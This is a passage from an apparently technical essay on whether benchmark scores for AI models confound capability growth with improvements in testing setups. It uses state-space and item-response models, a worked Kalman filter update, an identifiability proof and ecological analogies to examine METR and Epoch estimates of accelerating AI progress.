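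With drift, the 0.55 is the growth in capability plus the growth in aₜ. If setups improved by 0.15 units a year, capability grew by 0.40, which is outside the published interval. The interval reflects only how far the record-setting models scatter around the trend line, and steady drift changes the line's slope without adding scatter.

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The paper's capability estimates predict its logarithm well, with an R² of 0.85. But this agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker corroboration than it seems, because better scaffolds and larger token budgets can raise both measures. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay about the vertical axis of charts of AI progress, makes this point about the acceleration that both measures show in 2024.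 That acceleration may be a shared artefact of measurement.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues look for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the record-setting models and estimating the date of the break from the data. They count the change as an acceleration if the second slope is more than twice the first. With real scores, the break falls around April 2024, and growth rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold.

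Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. When capability growth doubled, the method usually took two to three months to detect the change under moderate noise. When growth didn't change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the method detected every true acceleration, an alarm at that average rate would multiply the odds of one by only 2.6, raising a 50% probability to 72%. They therefore recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

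The simulated scores come from the same formula used in the fit, with one fixed difficulty per benchmark, so the 38% includes only false alarms caused by noise. If capability grew steadily but setups started to improve faster, the method would correctly detect that scores had accelerated, but it would be wrong to attribute the acceleration to capability.

Later work leaves little doubt that the scores accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight growth curves by how well they predict later data. For the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three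 times as steep.

Link drift from better scaffolds could easily explain part of the extra growth after the break, but scaffolds alone are unlikely to explain all of it. In Ho and colleagues' data, which end in November 2025, the extra growth adds up to about 0.54 units. If benchmarks typically have a slope of about 3, drift would have had to add about 1.6 logits on the average benchmark to produce all of that growth. That is more than Sol gained from OpenAI's harness settings, and it would have had to happen on nearly all benchmarks within 19 months.

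The effect of token budgets is harder to separate from capability. Epoch notes that within the same few months, models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and testers allowed more compute per answer. Of these, reinforcement learning counts towards capability and a larger token budget towards the setup. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 0.8 logits higher with the larger of its two compute budgets. But training enabled models like o3 to use so many tokens productively. An older model with the same budget would probably have gained much less, so we can't cleanly divide the gain between weights and setup.

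In Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, models have only five attempts to write working code and cannot use external tools. A single straight line fits the scores best, as one would expect if improved setups had caused the acceleration elsewhere. Epoch suggests another explanation, that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

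The timing of the breaks at different companies is better evidence. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break in the ECI came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break that year but a similar one in late 2025. If testers everywhere had simply adopted better scaffolds, both companies' scores should have accelerated at about the same time. The staggered breaks suggest that something changed at each company, most likely how it trained its models. They do not rule out changes in setup that affected one company's models first, such as large token budgets that only reasoning models could use. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges.

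### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The same problem came up in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, so it matters whether the true factor is 2 or 1.5.

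The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and is only sparsely connected to Epoch's public scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

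Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied only the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic staff. It did not run the unreleased models itself, so it could not test a 2024 model and an unreleased 2026 model in the same harness. The estimate of 1.9 depends on Anthropic having tested its older and newer models in comparable ways.

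METR considered one possibility that resembles link drift. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4, and one of its two explanations was that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low. Weak elicitation of the older models could have this effect. An earlier analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, reports Anthropic's estimate that AECI was growing by 15.5 points a year before the acceleration. Suppose scores were four points too low until October 2025 and accurate afterwards. The correction would add four points to measured growth over the following year, and a true speed-up of 1.6 would look like almost 1.9.

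METR's other explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. The staggered breaks suggest a further explanation, which is that OpenAI's progress had already sped up near the start of METR's comparison period, so including its models makes the earlier pace faster and the later speed-up smaller. If so, the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is unrelated to elicitation.

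A one-time improvement in testing would also produce a jump followed by growth at the old rate. The data could reasonably be read that way in the spring. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, gave a speed-up of 1.86 or 4.28 depending on which earlier model marked the break, which suggests that the estimate depended heavily on a single new point. Brinsa reports that newer unreleased models have since made a lasting change look more plausible than a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. For elicitation alone to explain this pattern, test setups would have had to keep improving faster than before throughout the year.

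The finding does not depend entirely on Anthropic's internal tests, since nostalgebraist sees the late-2025 break in the public ECI too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also present evidence from METR's own tests of public models, though they add that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The most useful evidence against link drift may be in what Anthropic redacted. METR saw internal data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and estimates of algorithmic progress. Text prediction does not use an agent scaffold, so better scaffolds could not have produced an acceleration there. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

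## A state-space model for benchmark scores with a moving link

The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks but holds every link constant. The moose model lets the link vary but uses only one kind of count. A model for tracking AI progress needs both multiple benchmarks and links that can vary, and no one seems to have published one for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives a general formula in which a score depends on capability, the benchmark's version, the testing protocol, the budget, the judge and the date. Costa uses the formula to lay out what a forecast assumes and does not fit it to data. The model below combines published parts into one that an analyst could fit.

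### From moose to benchmarks

Most terms of the moose model have a counterpart in benchmark testing:

| Moose model | Benchmark model |
|---|---|
| Log of the herd size | Capability, θ |
| Recruitment | Average growth, μ |
| Moose seen | Questions answered correctly |
| Sightings per hour | Score |
| Hours of looking | Number of questions |
| Log of countability | Position of the link, c |
| Males and females share one countability | Models tested in the same setup share one c |
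| Unbiased survey | Anchor |
| Harvest | No clear counterpart |

The survey is the hardest term to replace. Countability doesn't affect an aerial survey, but nothing measures an AI model's capability as directly. An anchor is only a measurement that the analyst assumes has stayed the same, such as a test run with identical software for years. However, an anchor only has to show how much capability has changed, whereas a survey has to show how many moose there are, because the zero of a capability scale is arbitrary and managers need the actual number of moose.

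Anchors can be much rarer than scores. *Hierarchical Bayesian integrated modeling of age- and sex-structured wildlife population dynamics* (Mukhopadhyay, Piepho and colleagues, 2021) combined 174 months of ground counts of topi, an antelope, in Kenya's Masai Mara with occasional aerial surveys. The monthly counts show seasonal changes, and the surveys provide the total population.

The moose model gains information from harvests because their size is known. The benchmark model has no equivalent source, because nobody removes a known amount of capability from an AI model. Developers can weaken an AI model, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, but they would have to measure the lost capability with a test, which has its own link between capability and score.

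### The equations

The full model is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + μ + ηₜ

logit(y_bt) = λ_b(θₜ − d_b) + c_bt + ε_bt

where y_bt is the score on benchmark b at time t. The state equation is the same as in the simple version. In the score equation, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty and λ_b its slope, which the ECI calls D_b and α_b. The new term is c_bt, the position of the link. If it rises by 0.5, a model with unchanged weights scores half a logit higher.

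The noise ε_bt has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)) in logits, where n is the number of questions and p is the success rate, so the same number of questions gives a much noisier logit near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes how slope, difficulty and noise together determine how precisely a score measures capability. With a steeper slope, the same error in the score corresponds to a smaller error in θ.

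Without c_bt, the score equation is close to the one Epoch AI uses now. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the ECI, which gives a probability distribution for each model's capability. Each benchmark has its own scatter, σ_b, the standard deviation of scores around an expected score of 50%. If setups differ haphazardly from model to model, σ_b is larger and the capability intervals are wider, as they should be. But σ_b cannot account for a steady improvement in setups, which is counted as a gain in capability. The index also has no state equation, because Epoch makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date.

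Adding c_bt moves a benchmark's whole curve up or down by the same number of logits, but a change in testing can also alter the slope. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. Each doubling of the horizon in version 1.0 corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 in version 1.1, although with so few systems the true factor could be barely above 2. After a revision that large, it is safer to treat the new version as a separate benchmark with its own slope and difficulty.

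### Dynamic item response models

The closest published relative of this model comes from education. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing*, studied pupils in Mississippi who took computer-based reading tests at irregular intervals. A *dynamic item response model* adds a state equation to item response theory, so that a pupil's ability can change between tests. Leaving out a term that slows growth at high ability, theirs is

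θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + gΔₜ + wₜ

logit(pₜ) = θₜ − dₜ + (effect of the day) + (effect of the test)

Here g is the pupil's growth rate, Δₜ is the number of days since the last test and wₜ is an unpredictable change. The effect of the day covers things like illness or mood. It shifts all of that day's answers together, as c_bt shifts all the answers on a benchmark. The effect of the test covers things like how well the pupil understood a particular article. Wang and colleagues fitted the model to 25 pupils and found clear evidence of both effects in almost all of them.

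Some pupils' estimated ability dropped after a long break. Wang and colleagues suggest that these pupils may have read little during the holidays and become worse readers, or may have been out of practice with the testing software. Worse reading would change θ, while lack of practice would change the link. The model's day effects are independent of each other, so it can represent a lasting loss of practice only as a loss of ability.

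Irregular test dates help to separate changes in ability from day-to-day variation in performance. The variance of wₜ grows with the time since the last test, because ability has had longer to change, but a bad day is no more likely after a long gap than after a short one. Wang and colleagues warn that equally spaced tests carry a substantial risk of confusing the two kinds of variation. AI models also come out at irregular intervals, but this helps only if the link fluctuates like a pupil's mood, because a link that drifts also moves further in a longer gap.

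Another advantage of the pupils' model is that its anchor, the difficulty of each article, doesn't depend on anyone's answers. The company behind the tests calculated it from the article's vocabulary and sentence structure. AI testers have no comparable formula for the difficulty of a software task for an AI agent.

### Which date t refers to

So far t has stood for one date, but a test involves two. A model's capability is fixed when its developer finishes training, while the link depends on when and how someone runs the test. For most scores the two dates are close, because testers usually run a model soon after its release. When someone retests an old model, the score combines an old θ with a new c, so the data should include both dates.

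Releases come at irregular intervals, so the average growth and the variance of the surprise in the state equation should both be proportional to the time since the last release. Wallin and Wallin divide the yearly variance for a moose herd the same way, giving a quarter to the three months around the hunt and the rest to the other nine months. If the yearly variance of capability surprises is 0.09, a one-month gap has a variance of 0.0075, or a standard deviation of about 0.09 logits, compared with 0.3 for a full year.

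When two labs release models on the same day, a single θₜ can't describe both. One solution is to define θₜ as the frontier, the capability of the best model available at time t. This is simple, and many people want to know how capable the best model is. But it uses only record scores, and a lucky score can stand as the record for months. It also fits the state equation poorly, because the random surprise can be negative but the best available capability doesn't fall unless a developer withdraws a model.

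The alternative is to give each model m its own capability:

θ_m = Tₜ + u_m

The trend Tₜ follows the state equation, and u_m is how far model m lies above or below it. Two models released on the same day share Tₜ, but each has its own u_m. The small, cheap models that labs release alongside their flagships need a separate average, because otherwise a month with many of them would look like a slowdown.

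Ho and colleagues also estimate a separate capability for each model, but without a trend. They fit the growth rate afterwards, to the models that set records, which keeps assumptions about growth out of the capability estimates. However, the estimate for a new model with few scores is very uncertain, whereas a trend would pull it towards the estimates for models released around the same time.

Modeling individual capabilities around a trend seems better for most purposes, since an analyst can still work out the frontier from them. It also makes use of comparisons between models that share a setup. The difference between two such models on the same benchmark doesn't depend on c, just as the ratio of male to female moose doesn't depend on countability, but c still affects differences between models tested in different years.

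### Three assumptions about the link

The model's estimates depend heavily on how c_bt is allowed to vary. The moose model uses *independent variation*, in which the link takes a new random value each year around a constant average. For benchmarks, this suits accidental differences, such as a badly chosen prompt in one round of testing. But as with moose, a lasting improvement in the link will appear as growth in the estimates, so better scaffolds will look like progress in the AI models.

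A *random walk* lets changes in the link last:

c_bt = c_b,t₋₁ + ξ_bt

Each period, the link starts from its previous position and changes by ξ_bt. This fits scaffolds better, because testers who adopt a good one usually keep it or move to a better one. But it also makes a long series of high scores much weaker evidence of high capability, since the link may have moved up and stayed there. If the link also has an average drift, we cannot separate that drift from average growth in capability using the scores alone.

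Political scientists have long argued over a model with a drifting link. According to the usual indicators, governments' respect for human rights had not improved in 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the organisations writing the underlying reports had become stricter, looking harder for abuses and counting more acts as abuse. Fariss let the link drift for indicators based on these reports and held it fixed for records of extreme events such as genocides, which researchers update as new information appears. The model showed improvement with this drifting link, but none with a constant link for every indicator.

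Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced all the indicators of lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical upward trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. These results show that the trend came almost entirely from the records of mass killing, though Fariss could still be right that the reports got stricter. Similarly, if nine of ten benchmarks had freely drifting links and one had a fixed link, the long-run trend would come almost entirely from the benchmark with the fixed link.

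The remaining option is to tie the link to *known setup changes*:

c_bt = γ₁x₁ₜ + γ₂x₂ₜ + … + remainder

Each x records a feature of the setup, such as which scaffold the testers used or the logarithm of the token budget, and each γ is that feature's effect. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a static version, in which an agent's ability is the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect for the particular model-scaffold pair. In 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pair for 9%.

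Those shares are less informative than they look because 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold, and for most runs the prior largely determines how credit is split between model and scaffold. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models. The model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%, with an interval of 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks with a more standardised leaderboard, the scaffold's share was 8%. Model differences probably matter more than scaffold differences on these leaderboards, but Bulut's analysis has no time dimension, so it can't show how much of the rise in scores over the years came from scaffolds.

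Estimating the γs over time requires data in which the setup varies separately from the model. Starace collected such data at a single point in time by running five models in each of three scaffolds on the same GAIA tasks. Public leaderboards rarely have it across model generations. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that testers usually run new models in new harnesses, which makes the two effects almost impossible to separate. They avoided the problem by using LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that models answer without a scaffold. Such a benchmark could serve as a partial anchor. It rules out drift from scaffolds, though not from prompts or token budgets, and it covers only competitive programming.

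An analyst could combine two of these assumptions, using recorded setup changes where they exist and a random walk for the rest. The recorded changes would then explain the sudden jumps, and the random walk would widen the uncertainty to account for changes the testers didn't record.

### One update by hand

A Kalman filter updates estimates of hidden quantities each time a new observation arrives. Here, it divides a surprising score between capability (θ) and the link (c). Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so the expected logit is θ + c. Before the test, the estimate of θ is 1.0 with a variance of 0.09, and the estimate of c is 0 with a variance of 0.04. The two estimates are uncorrelated, and the noise in the score has a variance of 0.01. The new model then scores 82%, a logit of about 1.5.

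1. The expected logit was 1.0 + 0 = 1.0, so the surprise is 0.5.
2. Before the test, the variance of the surprise was 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.
3. Capability gets 0.09/0.14 = 64% of the surprise and the link gets 0.04/0.14 = 29%. The filter puts the remaining 7% down to noise.
4. The new estimates are θ = 1.0 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 1.32 and c = 0 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.14.
5. The variance of θ falls from 0.09 to 0.032 and that of c from 0.04 to 0.029. Their covariance, which was zero, is now −(0.09 × 0.04)/0.14 = −0.026.
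6. The correlation between them is −0.026/√(0.032 × 0.029), or about −0.85.

The update divides the surprise between capability and the link in a ratio of 9 to 4 because their prior variances were in that ratio. The score does not affect the ratio. A score half a logit below expectations would have lowered θ by 0.32 and c by 0.14.

The negative correlation means that the test has determined the sum θ + c much more precisely than θ or c alone. The standard deviation of the sum is now about 0.10, but that of θ is still 0.18. If c turned out to be 0.34 instead of 0.14, the estimate of θ would fall from 1.32 to 1.14.

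The link's prior variance therefore deserves as much care as the score, and 0.04 may be too small for public leaderboards. In Bulut's 35 runs, scaffold effects had a variance of 0.85. With that value, 89% of the surprise would go to the link, and θ would rise only to 1.05. But Bulut's estimate is imprecise and covers scaffolds from many teams. A tester who keeps to one scaffold and updates it occasionally should see much less variation.

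The assumption about how the link moves starts to matter with the next score. Suppose the next model also gets a logit of 1.5, average growth is zero, and the surprises in capability have a variance of 0.05. Under independent variation, the estimate of c returns to 0 before the test, so the second high score is new evidence of high capability and θ rises to 1.43. Under a random walk whose changes have a variance of 0.02, c starts from 0.14, so the score is close to the filter's prediction and θ only reaches 1.34. After two tests with identical scores, the two analysts' estimates differ by 0.09 logits, and the gap can widen if scores stay high.

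A filter uses only the scores available so far, while a *smoother* also revises earlier estimates using later scores. Wang and colleagues estimated the pupils' abilities both ways and found that the running estimates fluctuated much more and typically differed from the revised ones by about 0.29 logits. They also couldn't estimate the size of the surprises in ability from the running data and had to take it from the retrospective analysis. Similarly, the newest point on a chart of AI progress, which is usually the one people argue about, is the most likely to change later.

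### More questions and more benchmarks

A larger benchmark reduces the noise in the score but not the uncertainty about the link, just as more hours of looking could not separate the number of moose from how easy they were to count. With 484 questions and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the score is √(0.25/484), or about 2.3 percentage points. That is 0.09 logits, already less than half of the link's prior standard deviation of 0.2 in the example.

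The table repeats the update with different numbers of questions and the same prior variances:

| Questions | Standard error of the score | Standard deviation of θ, fixed link | Standard deviation of θ, moving link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 484 | 2.3 points | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Increasing the number of questions from 484 to 5,000 appears to make the capability estimate three times as precise when the link is fixed, but it adds almost no precision when the link can move.

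Real leaderboards show a similar limit. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how reliably agent benchmarks rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an unlimited number of tasks, reliability would approach

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_a)

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n_a the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks no longer appears. Most of the benchmarks in their main dataset had only two scaffolds, and even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097.

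This problem can distort trends more easily than rankings. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change a ranking if all the models use it, so Hardy and colleagues are right to leave such effects out of their formula for rankings. But in a chart of progress, only the newer models may have used the scaffold, and then its benefit looks like growth.

Adding benchmarks helps more than adding questions, because part of each link's movement is specific to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Much of that gain comes from covering a wider range of skills, but averaging over several links has a similar effect. In the example, ten benchmarks of 484 questions with independent links would reduce the standard deviation of θ from 0.18 to 0.07.

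However, the links are unlikely to be fully independent, because a better general-purpose scaffold or a larger token budget can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. If half of the link's variance is common to all ten benchmarks, the standard deviation of θ falls only to 0.13, and adding more benchmarks would barely lower it.

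## When capability and link drift cannot be told apart

Suppose the best model of each year takes the same benchmark, and the logits of the scores over three years are 0, 1, 2 and 3. In percentages, the score climbs from 50% to 95%. If the benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, each logit is the sum of capability θ and the position of the link c. Many histories add up to these scores, and here are three of them:

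| World | Capability growth per year | Link drift per year | θ in years 0 to 3 | c in years 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 | 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

In world A, the models improved and the testing stayed the same. In world C, the newest model is no more capable than the first, but testers have become much better at getting answers out of models. No statistical method can pick out the true world from these four scores. A fifth score wouldn't help, because if the trends continue, next year's logit will be 4 in all three worlds. But if the year-0 model were re-tested under the year-3 setup, it would score 50% in world A, 86% in B and 95% in C.

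Someone who only wants to forecast next year's score can ignore the problem, since the forecast depends on the total of capability growth and drift. The problem affects only some questions about acceleration. Suppose the drift is steady but unknown, and scores start to rise by 1.5 logits a year instead of 1.0. Then capability growth has increased by 0.5 logits a year in every world, but by a factor of 1.5 in world A (from 1.0 to 1.5) and 2.25 in world B (from 0.4 to 0.9).

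The same arithmetic applies to AECI, Anthropic's capability index, which grew by about 15.5 points a year and then 1.9 times as fast. If steady drift contributed three points a year throughout, capability growth rose from 12.5 to about 26.5 points a year, a factor of 2.1. Drift exaggerates a speed-up only if it accelerates by a larger factor than capability does.

### The proof

The three worlds have no randomness, but adding it doesn't help if capability and the link are both random walks with a trend. Write yₜ for the logit of the score, to keep the formulas short:

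θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + μ + ηₜ

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + δ + ξₜ

yₜ = θₜ + cₜ + εₜ

Capability has trend μ, and the link has trend δ. The surprises ηₜ and ξₜ are independent and normally distributed with variances q and v, and the sampling noise εₜ has variance r.

1. Let sₜ = θₜ + cₜ. Adding the first two equations gives sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + (μ + δ) + (ηₜ + ξₜ).
2. The sum of two independent bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve, and its variance is q + v. So sₜ is itself a random walk, with trend μ + δ and variance q + v.
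3. The scores are sₜ plus noise. The probability of any series of scores therefore depends only on the starting value of s, on μ + δ, on q + v and on r.
4. Two sets of parameters with the same sums give every possible series of scores the same probability, so no series can favour one set over the other, however long it is.

Statisticians call such a model *parameter redundant*, meaning that its predictions depend on a smaller number of combinations of its parameters. Barraquand and Gibaud (2025), in *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology*, give the example of a lapwing model in which observers count only adult birds. The number of young per adult and the chance that a young bird survives its first year appear only as a product, so the counts determine four quantities, although the model has five parameters. The benchmark model has two starting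 levels, two trends and two variances, but its predictions depend only on the sum of each pair.

Even an analyst who knew both trends and both variances, and observed sₜ without noise, could not separate capability growth from link drift exactly. Each yearly change in s would still mix a capability surprise with a link surprise, and the remaining variance in capability growth would be qv/(q + v) per year. With q = 0.05 and v = 0.04, that is 0.022. This uncertainty accumulates as the record gets longer, so the standard deviation of total capability growth since the start is 0.15 logits after one year and 0.47 after ten.

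The second step assumes that changes in capability and in the link follow bell curves. If capability instead moved smoothly and the link jumped only rarely, when testers switched scaffolds, the shape of the changes would help somewhat in separating the two. But capability can jump too, as it may have done when reasoning models arrived, so an analyst would have to assume the shapes rather than find them in the scores. The trends can't be separated whatever the shapes are, because only their sum, μ + δ, enters the scores.

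### A link that fluctuates leaves a zigzag

The moose model escapes this result because countability varies independently around a constant mean. For benchmarks, the equivalent is cₜ = c̄ + νₜ, where c̄ is the constant average and νₜ is a fresh deviation with variance v in each period. The trend in scores is then simply μ, and the variances separate too. To see how, take the change in score from one period to the next, Δyₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁:

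Δyₜ = μ + ηₜ + (νₜ − νₜ₋₁) + (εₜ − εₜ₋₁)

A favourable setup in one period raises that period's change. The advantage then disappears, which lowers the next change by the same amount. Capability surprises don't reverse like this. The fluctuating link therefore makes neighbouring changes move in opposite directions, and their covariance measures how strongly:

Var(Δyₜ) = q + 2(v + r)

Cov(Δyₜ, Δyₜ₊₁) = −(v + r)

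Adding twice the covariance to the variance gives q. The analyst knows r from the number of questions (r is 0.01 for 400 questions and a score near 50%) and can subtract it from v + r to get v. An error in r would distort the estimate of v but not the estimate of q.

For a random-walk link, the same calculation gives

Var(Δyₜ) = q + v + 2r

Cov(Δyₜ, Δyₜ₊₁) = −r

The covariance now contains only the sampling noise, which the analyst already knew. The variance gives the sum q + v, and no other information remains to separate q from v.

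An analyst who uses the wrong pair of formulas can attribute all of the link's movement to capability. For example, if q = 0.05, v = 0.04, r = 0.01 and the link is a random walk, the changes have a variance of 0.11 and a covariance of −0.01. An analyst who believes that the link only fluctuates will calculate q as 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.09 and v as 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and so conclude that the link never moves.

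A real link probably changes in both ways, with accidental differences from test to test on top of lasting changes. The zigzag then shows the size of the accidental differences, but the lasting changes still cannot be told apart from changes in capability, so a strong zigzag is not evidence against drift.

### Shifts that slowly fade

Some changes in the link last for a while and then wear off. A prompt that testers tuned for one generation of models, for example, may help each later generation less. The simplest version is

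cₜ = φcₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

where φ (phi) is the fraction of a shift that survives to the next period. If φ is 0, the link fluctuates independently, and if φ is 1, it is a random walk. For values in between, and once the link has settled into its usual range,

Var(Δyₜ) = q + 2v/(1 + φ) + 2r

Cov(Δyₜ, Δyₜ₊₁) = −r − v(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

At longer gaps the sampling noise drops out, and the covariance between changes k periods apart is −vφᵏ⁻¹(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). Each of these covariances is φ times the one before, so their ratio gives φ. Any one of them then gives v, and the variance gives q. With unlimited data, capability can therefore always be separated from a fading link.

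The next table shows how large the differences are for the same values of q, v and r as before:

| Link | Variance of changes | Covariance, one period apart | Covariance, two periods apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (φ = 0) | 0.150 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Half of a shift survives (φ = 0.5) | 0.123 | −0.023 | −0.007 |
| Nine tenths survive (φ = 0.9) | 0.112 | −0.012 | −0.002 |
| Random walk (φ = 1) | 0.110 | −0.010 | 0 |

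The last two rows are almost the same. At φ = 0.9, changes two periods apart have a correlation of −0.017, compared with zero for a random walk. The standard error of a correlation estimated from n changes is about 1/√n, so an analyst would need about 14,000 changes for that difference to reach two standard errors. Pooling the evidence from every gap between changes reduces this to roughly 2,000, still far more than a benchmark can provide in the few years it stays informative.

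In the extreme rows, neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.33 with an independent link and −0.09 with a random walk. Telling even these two cases apart takes about 70 changes, or nearly six years of monthly frontier releases on a single benchmark.

### What ecologists found when they tried

Two hidden quantities can be separated by their behaviour over time only if they behave differently. Ecologists have met a related problem in studying density dependence. In many animal populations, growth slows when numbers are high, which pulls the population back towards an average. Knape showed in *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data* (2008) that when the strength of density dependence and both error variances are unknown, a linear state-space model has identification problems for certain parameter values. In populations that return steadily to their average, stronger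 density dependence was harder to estimate.

The reason is clearest in the extreme case where the pull is so strong that each year's population is independent of the last. Population surprises and counting errors are then both new noise every year, and the counts show only their sum. The benchmark proof has the same result, although its two quantities persist instead of vanishing after a year.

The problems disappeared in Knape's analysis when the observation variance was known. The observation variance in an ecological model corresponds to v + r in the benchmark model. Benchmark testers can calculate r, but they don't know v.

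Apart from such special values, the parameters of the standard models are identifiable in theory. Barraquand and Gibaud examined the basic case, a population that returns to its average and that observers count with independent errors. They used its spectral density, which describes how much of a series' variation is slow and how much is fast, to prove that all three parameters are identifiable. They concluded that the failures ecologists kept reporting came from series that were too short or varied too little. Their proof assumes a series that has settled around a steady level, which benchmark scores haven't, but the zigzag formulas above give the same result for capability that keeps growing.

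They also found an exception: the basic model is no longer identifiable if population surprises and observation errors are correlated. Bad weather, for instance, could both reduce a population's growth and make the animals harder to see. The same problem could easily occur in AI testing, where a lab might release an unusually good model together with an unusually good scaffold. If κ (kappa) is the covariance between a capability surprise and the link's deviation in the same period, the covariance between neighbouring changes becomes −(v + κ + r). The analyst can still recover q, but can recover only the sum of v and κ, and needs their separate values to divide a surprising score between capability and the link.

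Auger-Méthé and colleagues used 1,400 simulated series of 100 observations each to test how often estimates go wrong when they should work in theory. The true state kept 70% of its value from one step to the next, and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.1. The random shocks to the state had one of seven sizes, from a tenth of the measurement error to ten times as large, with 200 series for each size. They then estimated all the parameters and the hidden states, and compared the results with those the true parameters would have given.

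In 29.6% of the series, the error in the estimated states was more than 50% larger than with the true parameters. Supplying the true size of the measurement error reduced this share to 5.0%. In the bad cases examined closely, the estimated measurement error was close to zero, so the estimated states followed the observations almost exactly. For benchmarks, this error would mean counting every fluctuation in the scores as a change in capability. Using series of 500 observations reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and it also appeared in two other software packages, one of them Bayesian.

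These failure rates probably overstate the danger for benchmarks somewhat. The problems were less apparent when the state kept nearly all of its value from step to step, or when it was a random walk, as capability is in the benchmark model. But AI testing rarely yields the 100 observations used in the simulations, and the simulated measurement error was independent from step to step, which makes estimation easier.

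Auger-Méthé and colleagues encountered this problem when they estimated how much energy 15 polar bears spent walking on drifting sea ice. A GPS collar records the combined movement of the bear and the ice, much as a benchmark score combines capability and link drift. The researchers subtracted the ice drift using separate but very noisy data. For three of the bears, the model estimated a much lower error in the ice data than for the others. Those three bears also had estimated walking distances at the high end of the range, and simulations of similar paths produced the same pattern. The model therefore sometimes counted noise in the drift data as walking, even with daily measurements of the drift. Benchmark analysts usually have no measurements of link drift.

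### Several benchmarks

Suppose testing improves in a way that moves every benchmark in proportion to its slope, so that c_bt = λ_b gₜ for some gₜ that rises over time. The score equation for several benchmarks then becomes

y_bt = λ_b(θₜ + gₜ − d_b) + ε_bt

As in the ECI, capability and drift appear only as a sum, however many benchmarks there are.

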